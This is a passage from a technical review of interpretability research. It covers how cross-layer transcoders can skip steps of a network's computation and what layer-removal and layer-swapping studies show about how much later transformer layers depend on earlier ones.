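Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, it reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which means that the layers share considerable structure. However, when training used a lot of computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded in the layers before and after it, often gradually. We would expect this pattern if several layers built a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that amplification would look the same.

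The features also changed direction from layer to layer, even where they remained strong. One persisted through the whole model while its direction turned rapidly. So the layers don't simply leave these features untouched in the stream. This makes multi-step circuits harder to recognise, because when layer 6 writes in a new direction, it may have moved an old feature rather than produced a new one.

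A smaller crosscoder, trained on the residual stream before one MLP and on that MLP's output, offers some evidence that layers combine existing features. Its features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, those found only in its output, and those found in both. Some of the features found only in the output were more abstract than the features they were built from. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words like these. However, the input features could have come from any earlier layer.

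### Spread out on paper

A crosscoder feature that writes to many layers may not depend on many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared the two in crosscoders that covered eight middle layers of four language models. For each feature they took one number per layer and calculated

coherence = sum over layers / largest single layer

which is 1 if everything comes from one layer and 8 if all eight count equally. When the number was the length of the vector that the feature writes at each layer, the average in Pythia-410M was above 7. When it was the relative change in the feature's strength after they set that layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input, the average was only about 2.

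They then trained a modified version in which the layers share parameters and each layer's input is randomly missing 5% of the time. This roughly doubled the second average. In Gemma 2 2B, the modified version's feature for US states and cities had a coherence of 6.9, and its digit detector had a coherence of 1.0.

These figures describe the crosscoder and are weak evidence of how the model computes. If a feature stays unchanged in the residual stream for eight layers, a crosscoder can read it from any one of them, so a low coherence doesn't mean the feature is local. If layers are dropped during training, the crosscoder has to read from several in case one is missing, so a high coherence doesn't mean that several layers computed the feature.

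### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary crosscoder feature reads from all layers at once, so later layers can influence its supposed effect on earlier ones. To trace circuits, researchers need features that start at a particular layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried what they called cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed CLTs further in 2025 for their attribution graphs.

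Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, set out the difference from an ordinary, per-layer transcoder. Both compute the feature strengths z_l at layer l from the MLP's input there. Leaving out constants, their predictions of the MLP's output are

per-layer: D_l z_l

cross-layer: D_1→l z_1 + D_2→l z_2 + … + D_l→l z_l

The per-layer version can use only features that start at layer l. The cross-layer version can also use every feature that started earlier, with a separate matrix for each pair of layers. A 16-layer model needs 16 matrices for the per-layer version and 136 for the cross-layer version, so CLTs take a lot of compute to train. According to Draye and colleagues, the extra compute is worthwhile because without CLTs, similar features appear at layer after layer and fill attribution graphs with duplicates.

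If two layers work in parallel, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can describe the result with one feature that writes half of its output to each. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that such a description probably has a different causal structure from the model. A feature that skips from layer 1 to layer 10 might fairly summarize ten layers doing the same thing, or it might leave out eight layers that did something else.

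### A two-step circuit that disappears

Lange and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the second possibility can occur. They built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked, and trained a CLT on it.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons:

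e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has one neuron, which fires only if both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Two inputs show this:

| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
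| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both pairs differ, so layer 1 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and fires. In the second row, c and d are equal, so layer 1 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and doesn't fire.

Lange and colleagues trained the CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight layer-0 features, which wrote the final answer directly, and no layer-1 features. An attribution graph based on this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in one step and the XORs contributing nothing.

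In the real network, the answer depends entirely on the XORs. Removing the layer-1 neuron or cutting its connection to layer 0 makes the answer disappear. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and their layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h, as they should.

The shortcut works because the formula is true for only four inputs, and a single feature can recognise each of them. For example,

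ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

is 4 − 3 = 1 for the input in the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15. Four features of this kind, each writing to layer 1's output, reproduce i for all 16 inputs. Four of the eight features in the trained CLT did play this role. The other four recognised cases in which one of the XORs was false.

### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

One reader of the work argued that an unfaithful description matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. The input a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 exposes the four-feature shortcut. In the real network, e = 2 and the other three layer-0 neurons are 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. In the shortcut, the two features whose patterns have a true and b false receive 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, and the other two receive less, so the output is 0, whereas a transcoder that had copied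 the real neurons would have given 1.

Lange and colleagues liked the suggestion but didn't accept the definition, because two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. They are right when the question is how features form, since we want to know the steps. But testing a description on unusual inputs is still useful, because a disagreement with the network proves the description wrong.

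Researchers use a CLT to find out how a particular network computes its answer. This network uses two layers, so it matters that the CLT shows only one step. Another reader objected that this may not matter, because one layer would have been enough to compute the formula. That would be a good defence if the CLT were meant to find the simplest way of computing the answer.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

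Training a CLT involves a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. On the first input in the table, the real network has three active neurons (e, h and i), but the shortcut can represent all three with one active feature.

Giving that feature more layers to write to adds little to the penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, an active feature adds

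tanh(c × length of its output vectors joined end to end × its strength)

where c is a constant, and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. With c and the strength both set to 1, the penalty is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. A feature that writes to only one layer costs tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the other eight layers together add about 0.23. Nine separate features, one for each layer, would cost about 6.9.

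This discount is useful when the nine layers do contribute to one feature, but it is just as large when an early feature writes the result of a later computation. The crosscoders of 2024 used a larger penalty, the sum of the nine lengths, which gives 9 instead of 3. Lange and colleagues suggest going back to such a sum, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers.

Changing the penalty may not be enough. A reader who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 reported that using the sum made little difference to how the active features were distributed across layers. When Lindsey and colleagues instead limited crosscoder features to a window of neighbouring layers, performance declined steadily as the window shrank, and no window size kept most of the benefit.

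Shortcuts are also limited because they need a separate feature for every combination. Each XOR can be true in two ways, so an AND of ten XORs is true for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. The two-step network would need 21 neurons for this, while the shortcut would need 1,024 features. Only one of them would be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty would still favour the shortcut, but the dictionary might not have enough features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such lookup tables may be impractical in real language models.

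### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model well enough to repeat the test, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs that CLTs skip steps. If they do, their active features should be concentrated in early layers.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and found that layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way, with all layers sharing one loss, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The two tools differed mainly in whether features could write to later layers, so the comparison is fairly clean.

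In a larger model, the pattern is milder. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active features per token in total and lets the layers compete for them. A feature takes up one place however many layers it writes to, so by the argument above we would expect a strong preference for early layers. These were the results for a few of the layers, where an equal division would give each layer 10:

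| Layer | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 (the highest) | 14.4 |
| 36 (the last) | 0.9 |

The middle layers got the most features, and their outputs were also the hardest to reproduce. When every layer had ten features, the transcoder missed about 5 to 12% of the variation in the first few layers' outputs and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A CLT of the older type that Zhuo and colleagues trained for comparison also peaked in layer 16.

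Features are still skewed towards the early layers. Layer 3 received nearly as many features as layer 16, although its output is much easier to reproduce, and the last layers received few because earlier features already wrote much of their output. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. So the incentive to use early features seems real, but the extreme concentration in layer 0 isn't a general property of CLTs. Counting active features also can't show whether any particular step is missing.

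Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B provide a more direct sign. Lange and colleagues added up the contributions of features at each layer over several dozen prompts (their first write-up gives both 45 and 60). With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two tools, which therefore differed in more than whether features could write to later layers.

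### Two explanations of one word

One of the prompts was the MIT License, a standard software license that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty, and the two tools produce different explanations for this prediction.

With per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce the word "sell". One promotes all forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this evidence, the model appears to combine general grammar with some memory of the license. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its graph runs mostly from features for individual tokens in layers 0 and 1 directly to "sell", as if the model had simply memorised the text.

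To check whether the verb-list features were specific to the license, Lange and colleagues generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in 11 of the prompts with such lists and none of the others. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up.

This makes it likely that the verb-list features correspond to something general in the model that the cross-layer transcoder leaves out. But pushing the residual stream along a direction that favours one verb form would change the verb form even if the model normally chose it in some other way. Lange and colleagues concede that the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be adding a step that the model doesn't perform.

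### Ordinary transcoders can mislead too

That concession is reasonable, because per-layer transcoders have their own way of misdescribing a computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated it with a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each output depends on one input, and two neurons per input are enough to compute it. An ordinary transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these neurons.

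Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this input as a whole and writes all three outputs at once. The features for the three separate places changed so that they stayed off for this input. The transcoder had therefore memorised the input, although the layer processes it like any other.

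The reason is again sparsity, since a faithful description of the repeated input needs three active features and a memorised one needs only one. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether the extra feature appeared. Language models are trained on plenty of repeated text, including software licenses, so the problem could well arise there, although the toy model doesn't show how often.

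As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In the absolute-value layer, a small change in the first input affects only the first output, whereas in the transcoder with the memorised feature it affects all three. Penalising this difference removed the memorised feature, though the separate features were still slightly inaccurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B that real transcoders are still far from matching the layer's responses. A perfect match may not be desirable, because Olah expects superposition to add small effects with no purpose to those responses.

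### How a tool changes the apparent distance

The tools differ most in how far back they place a feature's origin. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), all of these became features in layer 1. A researcher would therefore trace a late Copenhagen feature to the Copenhagen feature before it in the first graph, but to layer 1 in the second.

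| What the network does | Per-layer transcoders tend to show | A cross-layer transcoder tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers each add part of a feature | Similar features in several layers | One early feature |
| One layer creates a feature and others amplify it | A chain of similar features | One early feature |
| One layer's feature becomes the ingredient of another | Two connected features | Two connected features, or one step that skips the ingredient |

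In the first two rows, the cross-layer version shows more accurately where the feature began, while the per-layer version can make it look as if each layer built the feature from the layer below. But the CLT also loses information. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph omits these interactions, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that it is unfaithful to the extent that the model really works this way.

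In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The shorter paths make the graphs much easier to read, but we can't tell from these averages alone how many of the missing steps were duplicates and how many were distinct parts of the computation.

Some findings don't seem to depend on the choice of transcoder. A review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original results with attribution graphs, using software that supports both kinds. The "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" is especially reassuring because it appeared in a CLT, whose training favors leaving such steps out, and again in single neurons, which involve no transcoder. A direct connection from layer 1 to layer 20 in a CLT graph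 deserves less trust. It could mean that layer 20 uses layer 1's output directly, or that the CLT left out the steps in between because its training favors doing so.

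## How much later layers depend on earlier ones

If layers build features out of other features, later layers must use what earlier layers wrote. The residual stream makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a layer could use only the embedding. If most layers did that, few features would be built from earlier ones, and it would hardly matter whether those earlier features came from the layer directly below or from one much further back.

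According to the refinement account, each layer makes a small correction to a representation that is already roughly right, and the corrections hardly depend on one another.

### Removing and reordering layers

The first evidence came from residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. A signal can pass through a block or bypass it, so deleting one block leaves half the routes through the network intact. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from a trained 54-block ResNet. Removing a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The error rate rose gradually as more blocks were removed, reaching around 20% with ten missing, compared with about 6% for the intact network. Reordering blocks also raised the error gradually.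 By contrast, removing any one layer from VGG, an image classifier without a running sum, reduced its accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues compared the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. They also found that nearly all of the training signal flowed along routes through only 5 to 17 of the network's 54 blocks. Even five blocks in a row, however, are enough to build fairly complicated features from simple ones.

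Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. Suppose a block receives h and adds a small change F(h). The loss then changes approximately as follows:

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · gradient

The gradient is the direction in which changing h would raise the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes F(h) to point against the gradient, and each block changes h slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. In trained ResNets, F(h) did point against the gradient on average, especially in the higher blocks.

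The approximation holds only for small changes. In two of the four networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the first few blocks changed the representation by up to twice its own size, and removing these blocks was catastrophic. They therefore concluded that the lower blocks learn new representations and the higher ones refine them. A block can also lower the loss while depending on earlier blocks, for example by combining two existing features into a useful third one.

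Transformers are similarly robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them.

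The swaps are a fairly direct test of the adjacent-layer account. Let g_i(h) be what layer i writes when it receives h, and let layer j come right after it. The stream after both layers is normally

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

and after the swap it is

h + g_j(h) + g_i(h + g_j(h))

After the swap, layer j can no longer use layer i's output, but it still has the output of the layers before i. If layer j built most of its features from layer i's output, the swap should ruin them. The damage is mild in the middle of the network, which is evidence against layers there building most of their features this way. But a model that keeps only 72% of its accuracy has still lost a lot, and later layers may repair some of the features that a swap damages.

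Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many layers of Llama 2 7B at once. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order lowered the model's scores gradually and did less harm than skipping those layers. The researchers also ran the middle layers side by side on the same input and averaged the results. Scores again fell gradually, except on mathematical word problems, where they fell steeply.

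Two of their results don't fit well with the idea that layers make nearly independent corrections. Feeding the averaged output back into the parallel layers, for three passes in total, improved the scores substantially, as we would expect if some layers need other layers' output before they can contribute. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one hurt the scores more than any other change, and soon lowered them to chance. So the middle layers do different things, even though they can use each other's output in almost any order.

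### Averaging over similar layers

The most recent argument for refinement comes from the way loss falls as models get deeper. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, consider a model whose L layers all estimate the same overall change to the stream. Each adds 1/L of its estimate, so each contributes an error proportional to 1/L. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

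total error ∝ √L × 1/L = 1/√L

Close to the best possible output, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Doubling L would halve that part of the loss.

To test this, Liu and colleagues took about 200 data points from an earlier study of language models of different sizes and split the loss into parts that depend on width, depth and the amount of training data. The depth part fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. In small networks trained to imitate a smooth sequence of steps, the exponent approached −3. They also found that most middle layers of Pythia-410M turn the residual stream by similar angles, and that these angles are smaller in deeper Pythia models.

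Small turns don't show that layers work independently, though. If the stream has length 20 and a layer adds a completely new feature of length 1, the stream turns by only about 3 degrees, even if every later layer relies on that feature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling. They also allow that layers may form groups, with averaging inside each group and different functions for different groups. Layers could then still build on one another, but the features a layer uses would come mostly from an earlier group, while its immediate neighbours would do much the same job as the layer itself.

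### Skipping one layer at a time

Deleting a layer and looking only at the model's answers can't show which later layers depended on it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked inside. They ran the 80-layer model Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems and recorded what each layer wrote. Then they ran the same problems with one layer, s, skipped and recorded the writes again. For each later layer l, they calculated

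effect of s on l = length of the change in l's write / length of l's normal write

An effect of 0 means layer l writes the same vector with or without layer s. If layer l normally writes a vector of length 5, and removing layer s changes it by a vector of length 4, the effect is 0.8. The reported effect is the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a late layer might use an earlier one only occasionally.

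Layers in the first half of the model affected later layers much more strongly than layers in the second half did, although skipping a layer in either half changed the model's output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers do important work but mostly independently of one another. Using the maximum strengthens this conclusion, since even the largest effects they found in the second half were small. It also exaggerates how much layers in the first half typically depend on each other, because it counts only the largest effects.

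A late layer could also compute something that the model needs only at a later word, with attention carrying the result across. To check this, researchers skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects only after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Consistent with this, when the model's final readout step was applied to the stream after each layer, the predictions became increasingly similar to the final one from about the middle onward. The later layers seem mainly to adjust the prediction for the next token.

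The direction of the writes changes at about the same depth. After the first few layers, the remaining layers in the first half mostly write against the direction of the existing stream, which suggests erasing, while those in the second half mostly write along it. Gerstner and Schütze found roughly the opposite for single neurons, but they compared each neuron's output weights with its own input weights, whereas this comparison is between a layer's whole output and the whole stream. A layer can strengthen the leading prediction overall even if many of its neurons weaken something else.

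### Which layers affect each other directly

Skipping layer 10 can change layer 30 directly, or it can change layer 11, which changes layer 12, and so on up to layer 30. Csordás and colleagues separated these cases by subtracting layer s's contribution only from the input of layer l, leaving everything else as it was in the normal run. The change in layer l's write then shows its direct effect. (The formula in the paper, as printed, would subtract everything written before layer s, but the text describes removing only that layer's contribution.)

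Csordás and colleagues mapped the direct effects between every pair of layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Strong effects between different tokens appear on the maps as scattered bright spots, and the interacting layers aren't necessarily close together. They found the same in smaller and larger Llama models and in Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, a single layer gathers information from many earlier layers at once and moves it to later tokens. Before about layer 40, that model's layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens.

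The maps have scattered bright spots far from the band of neighbouring pairs, which is evidence that at least some layers draw directly on much earlier ones. If each layer depended mainly on the one just before it, there would be little outside that band. The maps don't show how common such long-range dependence is, because nobody added up how much of what each layer writes depends on the layer just before it and how much on more distant layers. They were also made by removing one layer at a time, so if two layers supply the same signal, neither may appear important.

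### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, each step has to wait for the one before it. A problem with more steps should therefore use more of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

depth score = sum over layers of l × e_l / sum over layers of e_l

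Suppose only layers 10, 20 and 30 have an effect. If their effects are 3, 2 and 1, the score is 100/6, or about 16.7. If their effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is 140/6, or about 23.3.

They used mathematics problems with known difficulty levels and questions that require chaining several facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In individual arithmetic problems, they also replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average after each layer, to find the layer at which the model no longer needed that token. The model needed all the numbers, including those used in the last steps of the calculation, only until about the middle of the network. If it had worked through the steps in order, it should have needed the numbers for the last steps beyond that point.

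Csordás and colleagues see no sign here that the model breaks a problem into parts and combines the results. This seems to conflict with the "Texas" step that two other groups found between "Dallas" and "Austin". But the depth score averages over everything a layer does, and it would stay the same if a two-step answer used roughly the same layers as a one-step answer. Small shifts would also be easy to miss with 20 examples per level. The result is decent evidence that models don't use their later layers more for harder problems, but much weaker evidence that they never use intermediate steps. The architecture doesn't rule such steps out, since small transformers the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps.

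Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, layers switched from writing against the stream to writing along it 56 to 75% of the way up. Model size, training to write out long chains of reasoning, and the type of task made little difference. Another of their measures, based on when the prediction settles, was erratic, as they acknowledge. For one small model, it gave layer 1 on grade-school mathematics, layer 20 on common sense and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

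*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes instead that models use their depth flexibly. Predictions of easy tokens, such as function words, settle in early layers, while factual recall and reasoning need later ones. Both results could be right, because a model may need more layers to recall "Austin" than to predict "the" and still use the same range of layers for easy and hard mathematics problems.

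### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured dependence between layers in a way that extends to more than two of them. With layer j right after layer i, layer j normally writes g_j(h + g_i(h)). If layer i were missing, it would write g_j(h). The difference is what the two layers produce only together:

U_ij = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

Suppose the attention part of layer 5 brings in the information about "The", and layer 6 contains the "plural subject" neuron. The neuron writes (0, 0, 3) with layer 5 present and nothing without it, so U is (0, 0, 3). For two parallel copies of the neuron, U is zero.

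The measure therefore distinguishes work done in parallel from work that depends on an earlier layer. But U is nonzero whether the later layer builds on the earlier layer's output, amplifies it or erases it, so the measure can't tell these cases apart.

With three layers i, j and k, some of what layer k writes may depend on i alone or j alone. To isolate what requires all three, Kim and Lim compare four versions of layer k's write:

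U_ijk = (i and j present) − (only i present) − (only j present) + (neither present)

For example, suppose layers i and j each add 1 to a number that layer k reads. If a neuron in layer k outputs ReLU(number − 1), the four versions give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the neuron is active only when both layers contribute. If it outputs ReLU(number), they give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In this second case, layer k depends on both i and j, but not on their combination.

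The same pattern of adding and subtracting works for longer windows and requires 32 versions of the last layer's write for six layers. Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the window are present. They calculated this for windows of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, at several points during training. These are the averages for two of the models:

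| Layers in window | Pythia-6.9B, untrained | Pythia-6.9B, after 64,000 steps | Amber-7B, earliest version | Amber-7B, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The values rose during training in all 35 combinations of model and window size. In Pythia-1.4B, they stayed close to their starting level until the model had been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. So the growing dependence comes from training, not just from stacking layers.

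The value for pairs starts at 0.30 even though layers with random weights have no meaningful features to pass on. Any change to a layer's input still affects its normalisation and its nonlinear functions, so some of the 0.54 in the trained model may be dependence that doesn't involve meaningful features.

A value of 1.40 doesn't mean that 140% of the last layer's write is joint computation, because U combines writes from 32 runs. In 31 of these, at least one layer is missing and the others receive inputs that never occurred in training. If each of the 32 writes contained an unrelated deviation a quarter as long as the normal write, the deviations alone would give a total of about √32 × 0.25 ≈ 1.4. The high values for long windows could therefore partly reflect abnormal outputs from layers when others are missing.

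### Removing the joint part

Kim and Lim then tested whether the models need the joint part. They subtracted U from the stream right after the last layer of the window and let the remaining layers run normally. For a pair of layers, this leaves

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)

which amounts to hiding layer i from layer j while keeping its output available to later layers. That is the experiment needed to separate parallel layers from dependent ones, here applied to whole layers instead of single features. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same length.

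They measured the damage by perplexity, the number of tokens among which guessing uniformly would give the same loss. Removing U did more damage than removing the random direction in all 35 cases. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose 6.6-fold with U removed and 3.0-fold with the random direction removed. For windows of three layers, the factors were 809 and 2.0, and for windows of six they were 1,253 and 898. In Amber-7B the differences were small, with factors of 1.1 and 1.04 for windows of four layers.

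The control is rather weak because a random direction in a stream with thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions that later layers read, whereas U consists of differences between real writes. A fairer control would have subtracted an equally long piece of another real write. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the joint part matters, but not that it matters more than other things layers write.

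A few early windows probably cause much of the damage. Swapping two neighbouring layers also hides layer i from layer j, and Lad and colleagues found that Pythia's middle layers tolerate swaps, so hiding a layer this way is unlikely to be so harmful at every depth. In Pythia-410M, the joint part became concentrated in an early band of layers as training went on. Removing whole layers from Pythia-6.9B also did more harm early in the network, where perplexity rose from 19.3 to 178.5 without layers 2 and 3, but only to 35.8 without layers 29 and 30.

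The main limitation of the adjacent-layer account is that the training and removal results cover only neighbouring layers. They show that neighbours depend on each other, but can't show that this dependence is stronger than dependence on distant layers. They also measure dependence for whole layers, not individual concepts. Suppose the vector a layer writes has length 10 and includes a concept of length 1 that depends entirely on the previous layer. If removing the previous layer changes nothing else in the vector, the measured dependence is only 0.1. A high value could likewise come from one strong signal unrelated to most of the concepts the layer computes.

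### How far the two studies conflict

Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of a model as a series of mostly independent adjustments, while Kim and Lim write that deep models don't merely accumulate independent refinements. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do. For neighbouring layers, the skipping effect and the normalised pair measure are the same ratio, except that one study takes the maximum and the other takes an average.

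Csordás and colleagues compare the two halves of trained models, while Kim and Lim compare trained models with the same models at the start of training. Dependence can grow during training and still be much weaker in the later layers than in the earlier ones. Both studies are compatible with a network in which early layers build heavily on each other and later layers mostly adjust the prediction. How weak the dependence is in later layers remains in dispute, and neither study's result settles this for the models and texts used in the other.

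For a third measurement, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained small models with about 400 million parameters and applied the skipping measure to the last three quarters of each network. In a standard 32-layer transformer, these 24 layers form 276 pairs, of which 23 are neighbours. Only about 1% of the pairs, or about three, had an effect above 0.45, so at least about 20 of the 23 neighbouring pairs fell below that threshold. This supports the view that later layers depend little on the layer just before them. However, dependence grows with training, and these models had seen only 8 billion tokens, compared with 134 billion for the Pythia models.

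The share of late pairs above the threshold changes considerably with the design of the residual stream. It was about 16% with Full AttnRes, which replaces the plain sum of all earlier outputs that each layer receives with a mixture whose weights depend on the input. It was 7% with hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several that the layers mix. Swapping two late layers changed the loss by more than 15% for about 8% of pairs in the standard model, 46% with Full AttnRes and 35% with hyper-connections.

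These two designs also made better use of extra depth. When Wang and colleagues replaced 16 wide layers with 32 narrower ones, keeping the total size about the same, the standard model got slightly worse and both alternatives improved. The weak dependence between late layers therefore seems to come partly from the plain running sum, and not from depth alone. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, two recent large models, use related designs, so findings from Llama and Pythia may not carry over to them. They may not behave like the two original designs either, because simplified or constrained versions of those designs gained less from depth in the small models.

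## How training produces features and their connections

The neuron that detects "The parents" would work the same way whether training or a person had set its weights. An explanation of how training produces such weights therefore does not need to specify which features a layer combines on a given prompt.

### How one weight changes

The smallest network with two layers of weights has one input x, one hidden neuron h and one output:

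h = w1 x

output = w2 h

Let x = 2 be a "plural" signal, and let the output be the score of "are", which ought to be 1. With starting weights w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.5, the hidden neuron is at 0.2 and the output at 0.1, so the error is 0.9. Gradient descent changes both weights to reduce the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the standard rule gives

change in w2 = 0.1 × error × h = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018

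change in w1 = 0.1 × (error × w2) × x = 0.1 × 0.45 × 2 = 0.09

and the output rises to about 0.2. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity that reaches it from upstream and the error that reaches it from downstream.

How much each weight changes also depends on the other. The error is multiplied by w2 before it reaches w1, so if w2 were 0, w1 wouldn't change at all. Likewise, w2 changes only if w1 lets some signal through. A strong connection therefore grows from a weak one, in which the neuron happens to respond a little to the right signal and the next layer happens to use the neuron a little. Each weight then speeds up the growth of the other.

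In a transformer, both factors are sums. A neuron in layer 10 of a 20-layer model receives the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 9 added to the stream. Its error comes back from the final output and from every later part of the model that uses the neuron's output. The rule doesn't favour the adjacent layers, 9 and 11, so if layer 2 added a signal as strong and as useful as layer 9's, the neuron would come to rely on both.

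One theorem does link neighbours. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use an earlier result about plain stacks of linear layers, which have no nonlinear functions. If training takes infinitely small steps, then for any two neighbouring weight matrices the difference

W_next^T W_next − W W^T

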